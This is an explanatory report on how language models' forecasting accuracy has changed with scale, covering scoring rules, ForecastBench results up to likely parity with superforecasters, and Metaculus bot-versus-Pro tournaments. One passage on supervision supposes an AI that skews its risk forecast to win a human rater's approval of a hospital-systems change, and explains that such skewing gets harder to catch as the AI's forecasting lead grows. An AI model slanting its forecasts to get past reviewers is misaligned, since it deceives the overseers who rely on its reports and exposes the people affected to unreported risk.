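# How the forecasting accuracy of language models changes with scale

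## What forecasting accuracy, scale and a widening edge mean

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of estimating the probability of future events, such as a central bank cutting interest rates in March. People have competed at it in organised tournaments for years, and a few of them, called superforecasters, have built outstanding records. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same questions. A model reads the question and some background, often searches the news, and returns a probability such as 17%. Once the outcome is known, anyone can score that probability, so researchers can compare the models' record with those of crowds, markets and the best human forecasters.

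Two projects recur in this work. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that gives models new yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds tournaments in which AI programs ("bots") and hired human professionals answer some of the same questions.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. The score for a set of questions is the mean of the individual scores, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

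Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports f. The expected penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the added penalty for reporting something other than one's belief, and it is zero only when f = p. The second term doesn't depend on f, and when p is the best estimate that the available information allows, this term is the question's irreducible uncertainty. If p is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.16, while reporting 0.95 gives 0.1825. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when the honest report gives the best expected score, and strictly proper when no other report does as well.

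Many natural-looking scoring rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a naive rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, corrects this, since the honest forecast averages −0.45 and the 5% forecast −0.54 (higher is better). It also penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 when right and loses a further 2.3 when wrong.

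In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds argued, reasonably, that squared probabilities are hard to grasp intuitively, and proposed a "Brier Index" equal to (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. It converts ForecastBench's scores at the time, 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI, into 70.6% and 67.9%. They also called the index strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it measures the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards rounding every forecast to 0 or 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, conceded the error. The rankings were unaffected, because taking the square root of each forecaster's average Brier score doesn't change their order.

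A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happens. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a papal conclave. One forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. This forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish between the cardinals. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five of its 10% forecasts came true instead of one in ten, but it is more useful. It also has a better Brier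 score, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better). A model that has only learned base rates can therefore look very well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen.

Some questions ask for a quantity, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the forecaster submits a probability distribution over the possible answers. For these questions, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is easiest to picture as the sum of many Brier scores, one for each possible threshold, each scoring the forecast probability that deliveries will stay below that threshold against what happened. Lower scores are better. A distribution concentrated around the true figure gets a low score, while one that is very wide, or concentrated in the wrong place, gets a high one.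 If a forecaster names a single number with total confidence, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the true figure.

Metaculus mostly ranks its forecasters by peer score instead. This is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If three people give 90%, 70% and 50% to an event that happens, their peer scores are +42, +4 and −46. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. This makes them fair within a tournament but awkward for measuring progress between tournaments, because a bot's score can rise when the bot improves or when weaker bots join.

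### Why difficulty matters

A raw Brier score, where lower is better, can't be interpreted without knowing how hard the questions were. A forecaster who knows only the true frequency b of a type of event, and always gives it as the forecast, has an expected score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. So someone who only quotes the base rate for rare events can score better than a skilled forecaster of close elections.

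Mixing the questions does not solve this problem, because the ranking of forecasters still depends partly on the mix. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 50 coin flips and 50 of the rare events. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no foresight about the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.1 overall, and looks clearly better.

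Having everybody answer the same questions removes most of the problem, but models are released and retired at different times, and superforecasters are expensive. ForecastBench therefore uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. For questions taken from prediction markets, difficulty is measured by how inaccurate the market's forecast was. For questions built from statistical series, a regression estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. The adjustment reduces the penalty for a poor score on a hard question and the credit for a good score on an easy one. The method depends on overlap between the questions that different forecasters answer. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters, who gave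 their forecasts in July 2024, so they are compared through other models that link the two sets of questions.

### Which humans?

"Better than humans" can refer to at least five comparisons, and some are much harder to beat than others. The easiest to beat is the public. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through a survey platform and Facebook advertisements, and each spent about an hour on 20 questions. A crowd aggregate combines the forecasts of people who choose to forecast on a platform like Metaculus. A market price comes from people betting money. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, its price implies a chance of roughly 30%. The superforecaster median on ForecastBench comes from 39 people who worked over nine days, with an average of eight forecasts per question. The Pro team consists of forecasters whom Metaculus hires as a reference, and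 in the spring 2026 tournament ten of them answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. On the first ForecastBench questions, the superforecasters scored 0.096 and the public 0.121, where lower is better, so a model scoring 0.11 would have beaten the public but not the superforecasters.

Superforecasters stand out partly because they can forecast further ahead. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they told events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Whether the ForecastBench exercise measured superforecasters at their best is disputed. Good Judgment, a company that sells their work to clients, objected in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares improving machines with a frozen snapshot of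 people "working largely alone". The human forecasts are a frozen snapshot, but "working largely alone" seems overstated, because Karger and colleagues moved the participants into a group stage about halfway through, where they could read and discuss one another's forecasts.

Apart from the market price, these references are generally medians, and the median of a group usually beats most of its members. Suppose three events all happen. For each event, one forecaster gives a probability of 0.9, another 0.7 and the third 0.3, and each forecaster gives each probability once. Every forecaster's average score is 0.197. The median is always 0.7 and scores 0.09, which is better than any of the forecasters. This works because the forecasters make their large errors on different events. If they all made the same error, the median would be wrong too.

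Comparing one model with the median of a crowd favors the crowd, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results complained. An alternative is to compare single forecasters with each other, or teams with teams. Metaculus tried different team sizes in spring 2026 and found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though it warned that the differences among small teams were noisy. Comparing one model with a crowd doesn't measure individual skill, but it may still be the right comparison for somebody deciding whether to consult an AI or a panel.

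### What "scale" refers to

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the oldest measure of its size. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train the model. Many charts instead plot accuracy against release date, which is always public. Others use a capability index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number, or a similar stand-in, such as ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Karger and colleagues compared Brier scores with both these ratings and estimated training compute.

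These measures do not always rise together, since a newer model can be smaller than its predecessor and still better. Release date is especially hard to interpret, because a newer model is usually both stronger and trained on more recent news. Metaculus ranks a model only on forecasts from the first year after its release, on the grounds that performance tends to worsen as the training data age.

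Accuracy also depends on the effort that goes into each question. A scaffold is a program around a model that makes it search for information, split up the problem, forecast several times and combine the results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a scaffolded system from the company FutureSearch, which had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites within two minutes. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put ordinary models about six months behind these specialised systems. A chart that mixes the two kinds can show improvement that came from longer searches rather than a stronger model. For this reason, ForecastBench keeps one leaderboard for bare models and another that permits any enhancement.

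Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, with answers from 39 developers, concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone is using frontier models. This is almost inevitable, because if all the entrants use similar models, something else must explain the differences in their results. The finding does not show how much a better model would add. Outsiders also cannot easily work out the effort spent per question, since an audit cited by Xu and colleagues found that none of the eight papers it examined on AI agents reported running costs.

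### Three claims that people run together

An edge is the difference in accuracy between an AI forecaster and a stated reference on comparable questions. Suppose human forecasters stay at a Brier score of 0.10 while four increasingly capable models score as follows.

| Model | Model's Brier score | Humans' Brier score | Model's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
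| Third | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.01 |

Accuracy rises with each more capable model. The third model matches the human forecasters and the fourth beats them, but a single data point cannot show that the lead is growing. Extending the models' trend line could overstate future gains, because the last improvement was half the size of the earlier ones and irreducible uncertainty limits how low any forecaster's score can go. If that limit were 0.085 on these questions, no forecaster could lead the humans by more than 0.015.

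The claims also need different evidence. Several models and comparable questions are enough to show that accuracy rises with capability. Showing that AI has caught up also requires human forecasters for comparison and careful statistics, because failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding equality. Three publications from 2026 address whether AI has caught up. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, published in May, placed bots above the public and below the best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and said the results fitted parity better than a lead. Astral Codex Ten reported that AI equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions.

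Showing that a lead is growing takes more evidence. At least two models, and preferably several, must be clearly ahead of the same reference, with the more capable models ahead by more. Researchers also have to keep measuring human accuracy, because top forecasters now use AI in their own research. If that improved their score from 0.10 to 0.09, the fourth model's lead would disappear without any change in the model. The choice of units also matters a little. Kučinskas and colleagues found that switching from the Brier score to their index moved the projected date of parity from March to May 2027, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. For the same reason, a lead that seems to accelerate in one unit might be growing steadily in another.

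### Why a growing lead matters for supervision

The claim that AI's forecasting lead is growing matters most to people who approve or rate an AI's actions by their expected consequences. Suppose an AI proposes a change to a hospital's computer systems and puts the chance of serious disruption at 2%, where the human rater would have said 15%. If the two forecast equally well, the disagreement is a useful warning. If the AI is usually nearer the truth, the disagreement mostly reflects what the rater has missed. The rater cannot tell by judgment alone which cases are exceptions, including any in which the AI skewed its forecast to win approval. The rater's judgment keeps some value as a check while the AI's lead is small and steady, but loses that value as the lead widens. Research is also hard for a rater to check. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works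 with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model does in half an hour research that would take the author a week, so a rater with an afternoon could not repeat it. However, a rater needs forecasts of what will happen if the AI takes the action, and skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to those. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the models of the time did significantly worse on them.

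## The ForecastBench record from 2024 to 2026

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, ForecastBench is the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, so claims that AI has caught up with them depend heavily on it. Between 2024 and July 2026, its results went from a clear human lead to likely parity. All of the progress came from the AI forecasters, because the superforecasters made forecasts only once, in July 2024. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

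### How a round works

Every night a program collects questions from nine sources. Four are sites where people forecast or bet: Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five supply data: ACLED (political violence and protests), FRED and DBnomics (economic statistics), Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. Every two weeks the organisers draw 500 questions from the pool, half "market questions" from the forecasting sites and half "dataset questions", which the program writes from templates. In the round of 28 September 2025, one dataset question was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period of the preceding year. One market question was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September, so it had two days left to run.

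The organisers fix the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people when there is a human round. AI teams get the questions 24 hours before the deadline. Dataset questions come with the latest figure in the series, such as the current inflation rate. Market questions come with the shown price, which is the price or crowd forecast on the day the organisers fixed the questions. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, covering dates from a week to ten years away.

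Nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are made, so they cannot be in any model's training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the leaderboard, says the benchmark has no risk of training contamination. This is the benchmark's main advantage over tests on past questions.

The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill. Dataset questions depend largely on looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which suits language models, while market questions often need judgment about one-off events. The two types overlap, however. Good Judgment pointed out that the institute's own examples of market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database would help a lot with the first, and climate records with the second. *The Copier Line*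 (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public files, found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so many were close to settled when the forecasters saw them.

### Scores and leaderboards

The overall score is the plain average of a forecaster's dataset score and market score. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, along with 521 dataset items (counting a question once for each date), so one market outcome counted about nine times as much as one dataset outcome.

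For market questions, the difficulty adjustment takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts that of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and the event happened, the price's squared error was 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% had a squared error of 0.04 and gets an adjusted score of −0.05, where a negative number means beating the price. The program then adds the same constant to every forecaster's average so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by unadjusted Brier score.

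ForecastBench has three leaderboards. The preliminary board covers only dataset questions, and a system appears on it once 225 of them have resolved, usually about ten days after it forecasts. The tournament board covers both dataset and market questions and allows any method. Systems join it after 50 days because early rankings are unstable. Even then, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there. The baseline board is for models without access to tools, news or the market price.

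The baseline board is the most useful of the three for studying how scale affects accuracy, because its instructions stay the same while the models change. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the board. Part of its purpose may be disappearing anyway, because a capable model with web access can look up a market price without being told to.

### The first results

Karger and colleagues tested 17 models in the first round, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared the models with people on 200 of the questions, using raw Brier scores.

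| Forecaster, 2024 | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Claude, the best model, was as accurate as the public overall. It was already more accurate than the public on dataset questions but less accurate on market questions, even when it was given the crowd's forecast. This supports the institute's view of what the two kinds of question measure. The market scores are harder to interpret, however, because the paper scored forecasts on questions that were still open against the crowd's latest forecast instead of the outcome, which rewards agreeing with the crowd.

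Recent news did not help the models of 2024. Claude scored 0.127 with news articles and the crowd forecast, and 0.122 with the crowd forecast alone. The models were also poor at combining events. Half of the 1,000 questions in the original round asked about pairs of events, such as a record high for American shares together with a recession. GPT-4o had the best score of any model on these pairs, at 0.130. The superforecasters never answered these questions, but multiplying their probabilities for the separate events, as if the events were independent, gave a score of 0.076. The gap of 0.054 was about twice the gap on single questions.

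The paper also contains the benchmark's most direct evidence on scale. Models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings had lower Brier scores (a correlation of −0.68), and so did models with more training compute (−0.67). The fitted line for compute is

Brier score = 0.844 − 0.01213 × ln(training compute),

with compute counted in arithmetic operations. Ten times the compute therefore goes with a score about 0.028 lower, slightly more than the whole distance between Claude and the superforecasters.

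Extending the two lines put parity at an Arena rating of 1406, or at 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The compute figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁸, and the p-value of 0.046 implies that only about nine models went into the correlation. The models with more compute also tended to be newer and better in other respects, so the slope doesn't measure the effect of compute alone. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, came close to the threshold with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, but superforecasters still led the leaderboard that October. This is very weak evidence against the trend because the interval is so wide.

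### From a clear gap to likely parity

By October 2025, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues now used difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. GPT-4, released almost two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026.

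GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the prices it was shown, so its market score is a poor measure of skill. The baseline board avoids this problem by withholding the price. The best models' scores on its market questions improved by 0.036 a year, more than twice the 0.015 on the tournament board. This is probably the clearest sign in the ForecastBench record that newer models are better at forecasting without a price to copy, although they also have more recent training data.

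That month the institute opened the tournament to outside teams. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reports that a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from Cassi AI were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The xAI team only gave the model the question, web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. On market questions, it also reconsiders any forecast that is far from the market price.

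Cassi used o3 and GPT-5 for its forecasts in that round and finished ahead of the institute's own runs of the same models, so the extra accuracy came from the scaffold. Scaffolds also accounted for part of the improvement in the July 2026 results, since Cassi had refined its search and data sources after January. The tournament record is therefore good evidence of what AI systems can do, but weaker evidence of how much a larger or more capable model adds.

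In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By 13 April, three of them had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The company called the brief lead "noise in a small sample", which seems fair because the systems' scores were so close to the superforecasters'. On the tournament leaderboard, superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions.

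According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system first matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Dominus found that Cassi first passed them on market questions on 29 June. In July the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters overall. For Cassi, the test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that a difference this large would arise by luck about 41% of the time between two equally accurate forecasters. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. On the preliminary board, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, and the top three were from a company called Torchcast.

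The 17 entries are weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be, because some come from the same team and all are compared with the same superforecaster score. If the superforecasters were a little unlucky in 2024, every AI system looks better by comparison.

### Three scales

The published figures come on three scales, and numbers from different scales can't be put on the same chart.

| When | Questions | Scale | Superforecasters | Best AI |
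|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | Both kinds | Raw Brier score (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | Both kinds | Adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Both kinds | Adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| April 2026 | Market only | Brier Index (higher is better) | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Market only | Brier Index (higher is better) | 75.6 | 76.6 |

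Even scores on the same scale cannot safely be compared across dates. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the best AI score apparently worsened from 0.101 to 0.103. The gap to the superforecasters still shrank because their score worsened by more, even though they had made no new forecasts.

Dominus worked out why this happens on market questions. The superforecasters' adjusted market score is −0.0173, which means they beat the market price by 0.0173, and this score has barely changed. The program calculates the published index by adding the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool to this score and converting the sum. That average rose by 37% between April and August 2026 as harder questions entered the pool, so the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points.

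By the same arithmetic, Cassi's August score would have been about 81.5 on April's scale. That would make the best AI's gain between April and August almost six points, rather than the less than one point suggested by the table's last column. Percentage differences in error also depend on the average difficulty of the questions. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty, the same difference in accuracy would have made it about 33% larger.

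### The statistical bridge

The superforecasters and recent models answered different questions. For market questions, the leaderboard compares how much the superforecasters beat 2024 market prices with how much recent models beat 2026 prices. This comparison is fair if beating the market was equally hard in both years. It overstates the superforecasters' relative accuracy if prices became more accurate in between, perhaps because traders started using AI, and understates it if prices became less accurate.

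The comparison could also be misleading if the superforecasters happened to get questions on which the market is easy to beat. Dominus found that forecasters do improve more on the market price when it is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%. But reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the whole pool moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so their mix of questions did not give them an advantage.

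Dataset questions have no market price, so the comparison relies on a chain of older models, and each link adds error. If each link has a standard error of 0.005, three links have a combined standard error of about 0.009. The comparison could also be biased, because an old model's forecasts get worse as its training data go out of date. The regression could attribute this decline to harder questions, which would give newer models too much credit. To limit the problem, the institute excludes models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

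Small samples may matter more than any of this. On market questions, Dominus gives 95% intervals of −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters and −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi, which puts Cassi ahead by 0.005. The two sets of questions don't overlap, so the errors can be treated as roughly independent. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from a lead of about 0.029 for Cassi to a deficit of about 0.020. That deficit is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. The data are consistent with parity and with a sizeable lead for either side, so they can't establish that Cassi is ahead or measure whether its lead is growing.

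The institute acknowledges most of this. In its July announcement, it warned that the link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time and that results may change as more questions resolve.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has been the benchmark's most persistent critic. It has an obvious commercial interest, since it openly sells human forecasts that AI systems might replace. Its arguments differ a lot in strength, so each has to be judged separately.

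Critics are right that the superforecaster baseline has been frozen since 2024, and the institute accepts this. It is less clear what a new comparison would show. If AI tools have made superforecasters more accurate since then, the published comparison overstates how well AI compares with the human forecasts clients can buy today. The 2024 forecasts could still be a better measure of unaided human skill than new ones would be.

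The company also objects to the small panels. About eight superforecasters answered each question, while Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 and also uses structured aggregation and "red teams" that challenge the forecast. The number of people probably matters little. Suppose individual forecasts scatter around the group's shared view with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That scatter adds 0.04/8 = 0.005 to the expected Brier score when eight forecasts are averaged, and 0.0025 when 16 are. Doubling the panel would therefore improve the score by 0.0025, about an eighth of the October 2025 gap. Better discussion might help more because, unlike averaging, it can correct errors that everybody shares.

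The company also objects to the lack of updated forecasts. This affects both sides, since AI systems also submit a single forecast for each question in a round. But it means the benchmark doesn't measure updating, which superforecasters are known for.

The dataset questions are more of a problem because their templates and sources are public, so AI teams can build tools for exactly these series. The superforecasters of 2024 had no such preparation. A system tuned to ACLED and FRED may do less well on other data, though this doesn't make its forecasts on these questions less accurate. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026, which should help for a while.

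Another objection came from superforecasters who took part in the institute's survey of experts, published in February 2026. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecaster benchmark in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes respondents who thought an early win would mean little. One pointed out that new systems were arriving every two weeks, so one would eventually pass the benchmark by chance.

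This is a problem for any claim about the single best entry. Dominus counted 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, and the top score among so many will usually owe something to luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for several companies' systems all coming close to the superforecasters within a few months. The survey answers now look too cautious, at least if likely parity in July 2026 is any guide to when a clear win will come.

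Good Judgment and Telling the Future still disagree about how much judgment matters. Good Judgment wants questions that real decision-makers have chosen, and reports that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, gives judgment less importance. A year earlier, its author thought the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. The author now thinks that people often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long, and that an AI system can simply do the analysis. Both sides have a commercial interest, and ForecastBench results can't settle the disagreement while so many of its market questions could be answered from a database.

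### What a straight line can predict

The institute projects the date of parity by fitting a straight line to the scores of the few models that were the best of their time, over roughly two years, and finding when the line crosses the superforecasters' score. In October 2025 the gap was 0.020 and the rate of improvement was 0.016 a year, so closing the gap would take about 15 months. Counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 gives May 2026. The fitted line, which doesn't have to pass through GPT-4.5's own score, gave November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

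In October 2025, the projected date of parity was March 2026 for market questions and June 2026 for dataset questions, but November 2026 for the average of the two. The date for the average is probably later than both because each projection follows different models. GPT-4.5 was best on market questions and o3 on dataset questions, while a high overall score requires one system to be good at both.

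The trend lines were fairly accurate as short-range forecasts. In January 2026 they projected parity in June for dataset questions and in August for market questions, and the crossings came in May and late June. The projection for overall parity was less accurate. By the March 2026 update it had slipped to March 2027, about eight months later than the institute's announcement of likely parity, although the interval included July 2026. Kučinskas and colleagues also warned that the intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting the line, not the possibility that progress stops being linear.

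That possibility matters much more after parity than before it. If GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 kept improving by 0.016 a year, it would reach zero, a perfect score, in the middle of 2031. The compute line from the first paper also reaches zero, at between two and three thousand times the compute needed for parity. Progress has to slow down somewhere before that, but scores from the years when AI was behind can't show where. The superforecasters' score may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict or a long way from it. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published in August 2026, estimated about a 70% chance that AI would go far beyond top humans instead of levelling off near them.

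New forecasts from superforecasters would help with this problem as well as with the frozen baseline. If people and current systems answered the same questions on the same day, their accuracy could be compared directly, and repeating this would show whether the difference was growing. Good Judgment doubts that the autumn round will achieve much if it copies the 2024 design, and would prefer a continuous competition in which forecasters can update their forecasts.

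## Metaculus tournaments between bots and human forecasters

Metaculus runs two contests that make the comparison ForecastBench lacks, because people and bots answer the questions at about the same time. FutureEval, which began in 2024 as the AI Benchmarking series, is mainly a tournament for bots, but Metaculus also combines the best bots into a team and compares it with a team of Pro forecasters. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal competition, open to anyone, in which people and bots compete individually. The summer 2026 results seem to conflict, since a bot won the Cup but the Pro team finished very slightly ahead of the bot team in FutureEval.

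### How a FutureEval season works

In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, a new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Over half of the 297 scored questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The rest required a number or a choice between several options. Ten Pros answered a random third of the questions. They had three days for each one and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered these questions in the last 90 minutes of that period, and neither side could see the other's forecasts.

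The Pros are people with excellent records on Metaculus who also explain their forecasts clearly. To choose the bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros don't answer and takes the top ten, so a bot can't get in through good luck on the questions that decide the match. In spring the rule kept out Cassi's bot, which came sixth in the full tournament. Metaculus has used this rule since early 2025. The first season's method selected nine bots, and the next season's selection was quite different, so the 2024 scores are a little less comparable with the later ones.

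Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score for the question is then

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome ÷ Pro team's probability for it).

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 66%, and it happens, the bot team scores −9.5. An average score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a positive average means the bots won. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, while an average of −1 means about 1% less.

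### Six seasons against the Pros

The series has six scores so far, with no Pro comparison for autumn 2025. The last column, calculated from the intervals, shows how large either team's true lead would need to be to have an 80% chance of being detected in that season.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Detectable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 15 |
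| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 14 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 15 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 9 |

The bots of 2024 were clearly worse than the Pros. In the first season, the Pro median beat each of the 34 bots that had answered more than half of the Pros' questions, and 31 of the differences were statistically significant. The bots were also less consistent. When an event can happen in exactly two mutually exclusive ways, the probabilities of the two should add up to the probability of the event. The Pros' sums were 1.02 times what they should have been and the bot team's were 1.24 times, and most individual bots did considerably worse. By the end of the year, the top bot and the Pros were both well calibrated, but the Pros still won because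 they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The bot team then fell further behind, from −8.9 at the end of 2024 to −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, even though the models were improving. Part of this decline may be noise. Based on the intervals, luck alone would produce a difference of 11.1 points or more about 9% of the time. Metaculus noted that the bots' true score could have been around −15 in each of the first four seasons.

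Metaculus also added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, and bots did badly on them. In the second quarter of that year, the bot team scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −23.2 on numeric ones, but −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, which isn't very far from the 2024 scores. The bots' deficit grew over the series, but much of that growth probably came from the new types of question.

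The improvement between that season and spring 2026 is much harder to attribute to chance. The score rose by 18.8 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. The bots improved on every type of question, reaching −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. These scores by question type are rough because the samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

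The numeric score can also overstate how well bots forecast compared with people, because on some questions bots benefit from submitting their forecasts through software, while people have to draw a distribution on a screen. If the answer can only be a whole number, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers and score better for it. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem.

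The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the average score was close to zero. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Wilson reported a summer score even closer to zero, at −0.26 (two-sided p = 0.935), and found no significant change since spring (p = 0.784).

### How large a lead one season could detect

The summer p-value of 0.935 could mean that the two teams are very close or that the season was a poor test, and the interval it implies helps to tell which. The p-value puts the score about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 3.2 points and the 95% interval is about 6.3 points either way. The p-value for the change since spring implies nearly the same interval. Summer was therefore a less precise test than spring, when the interval was 3.6 points either way.

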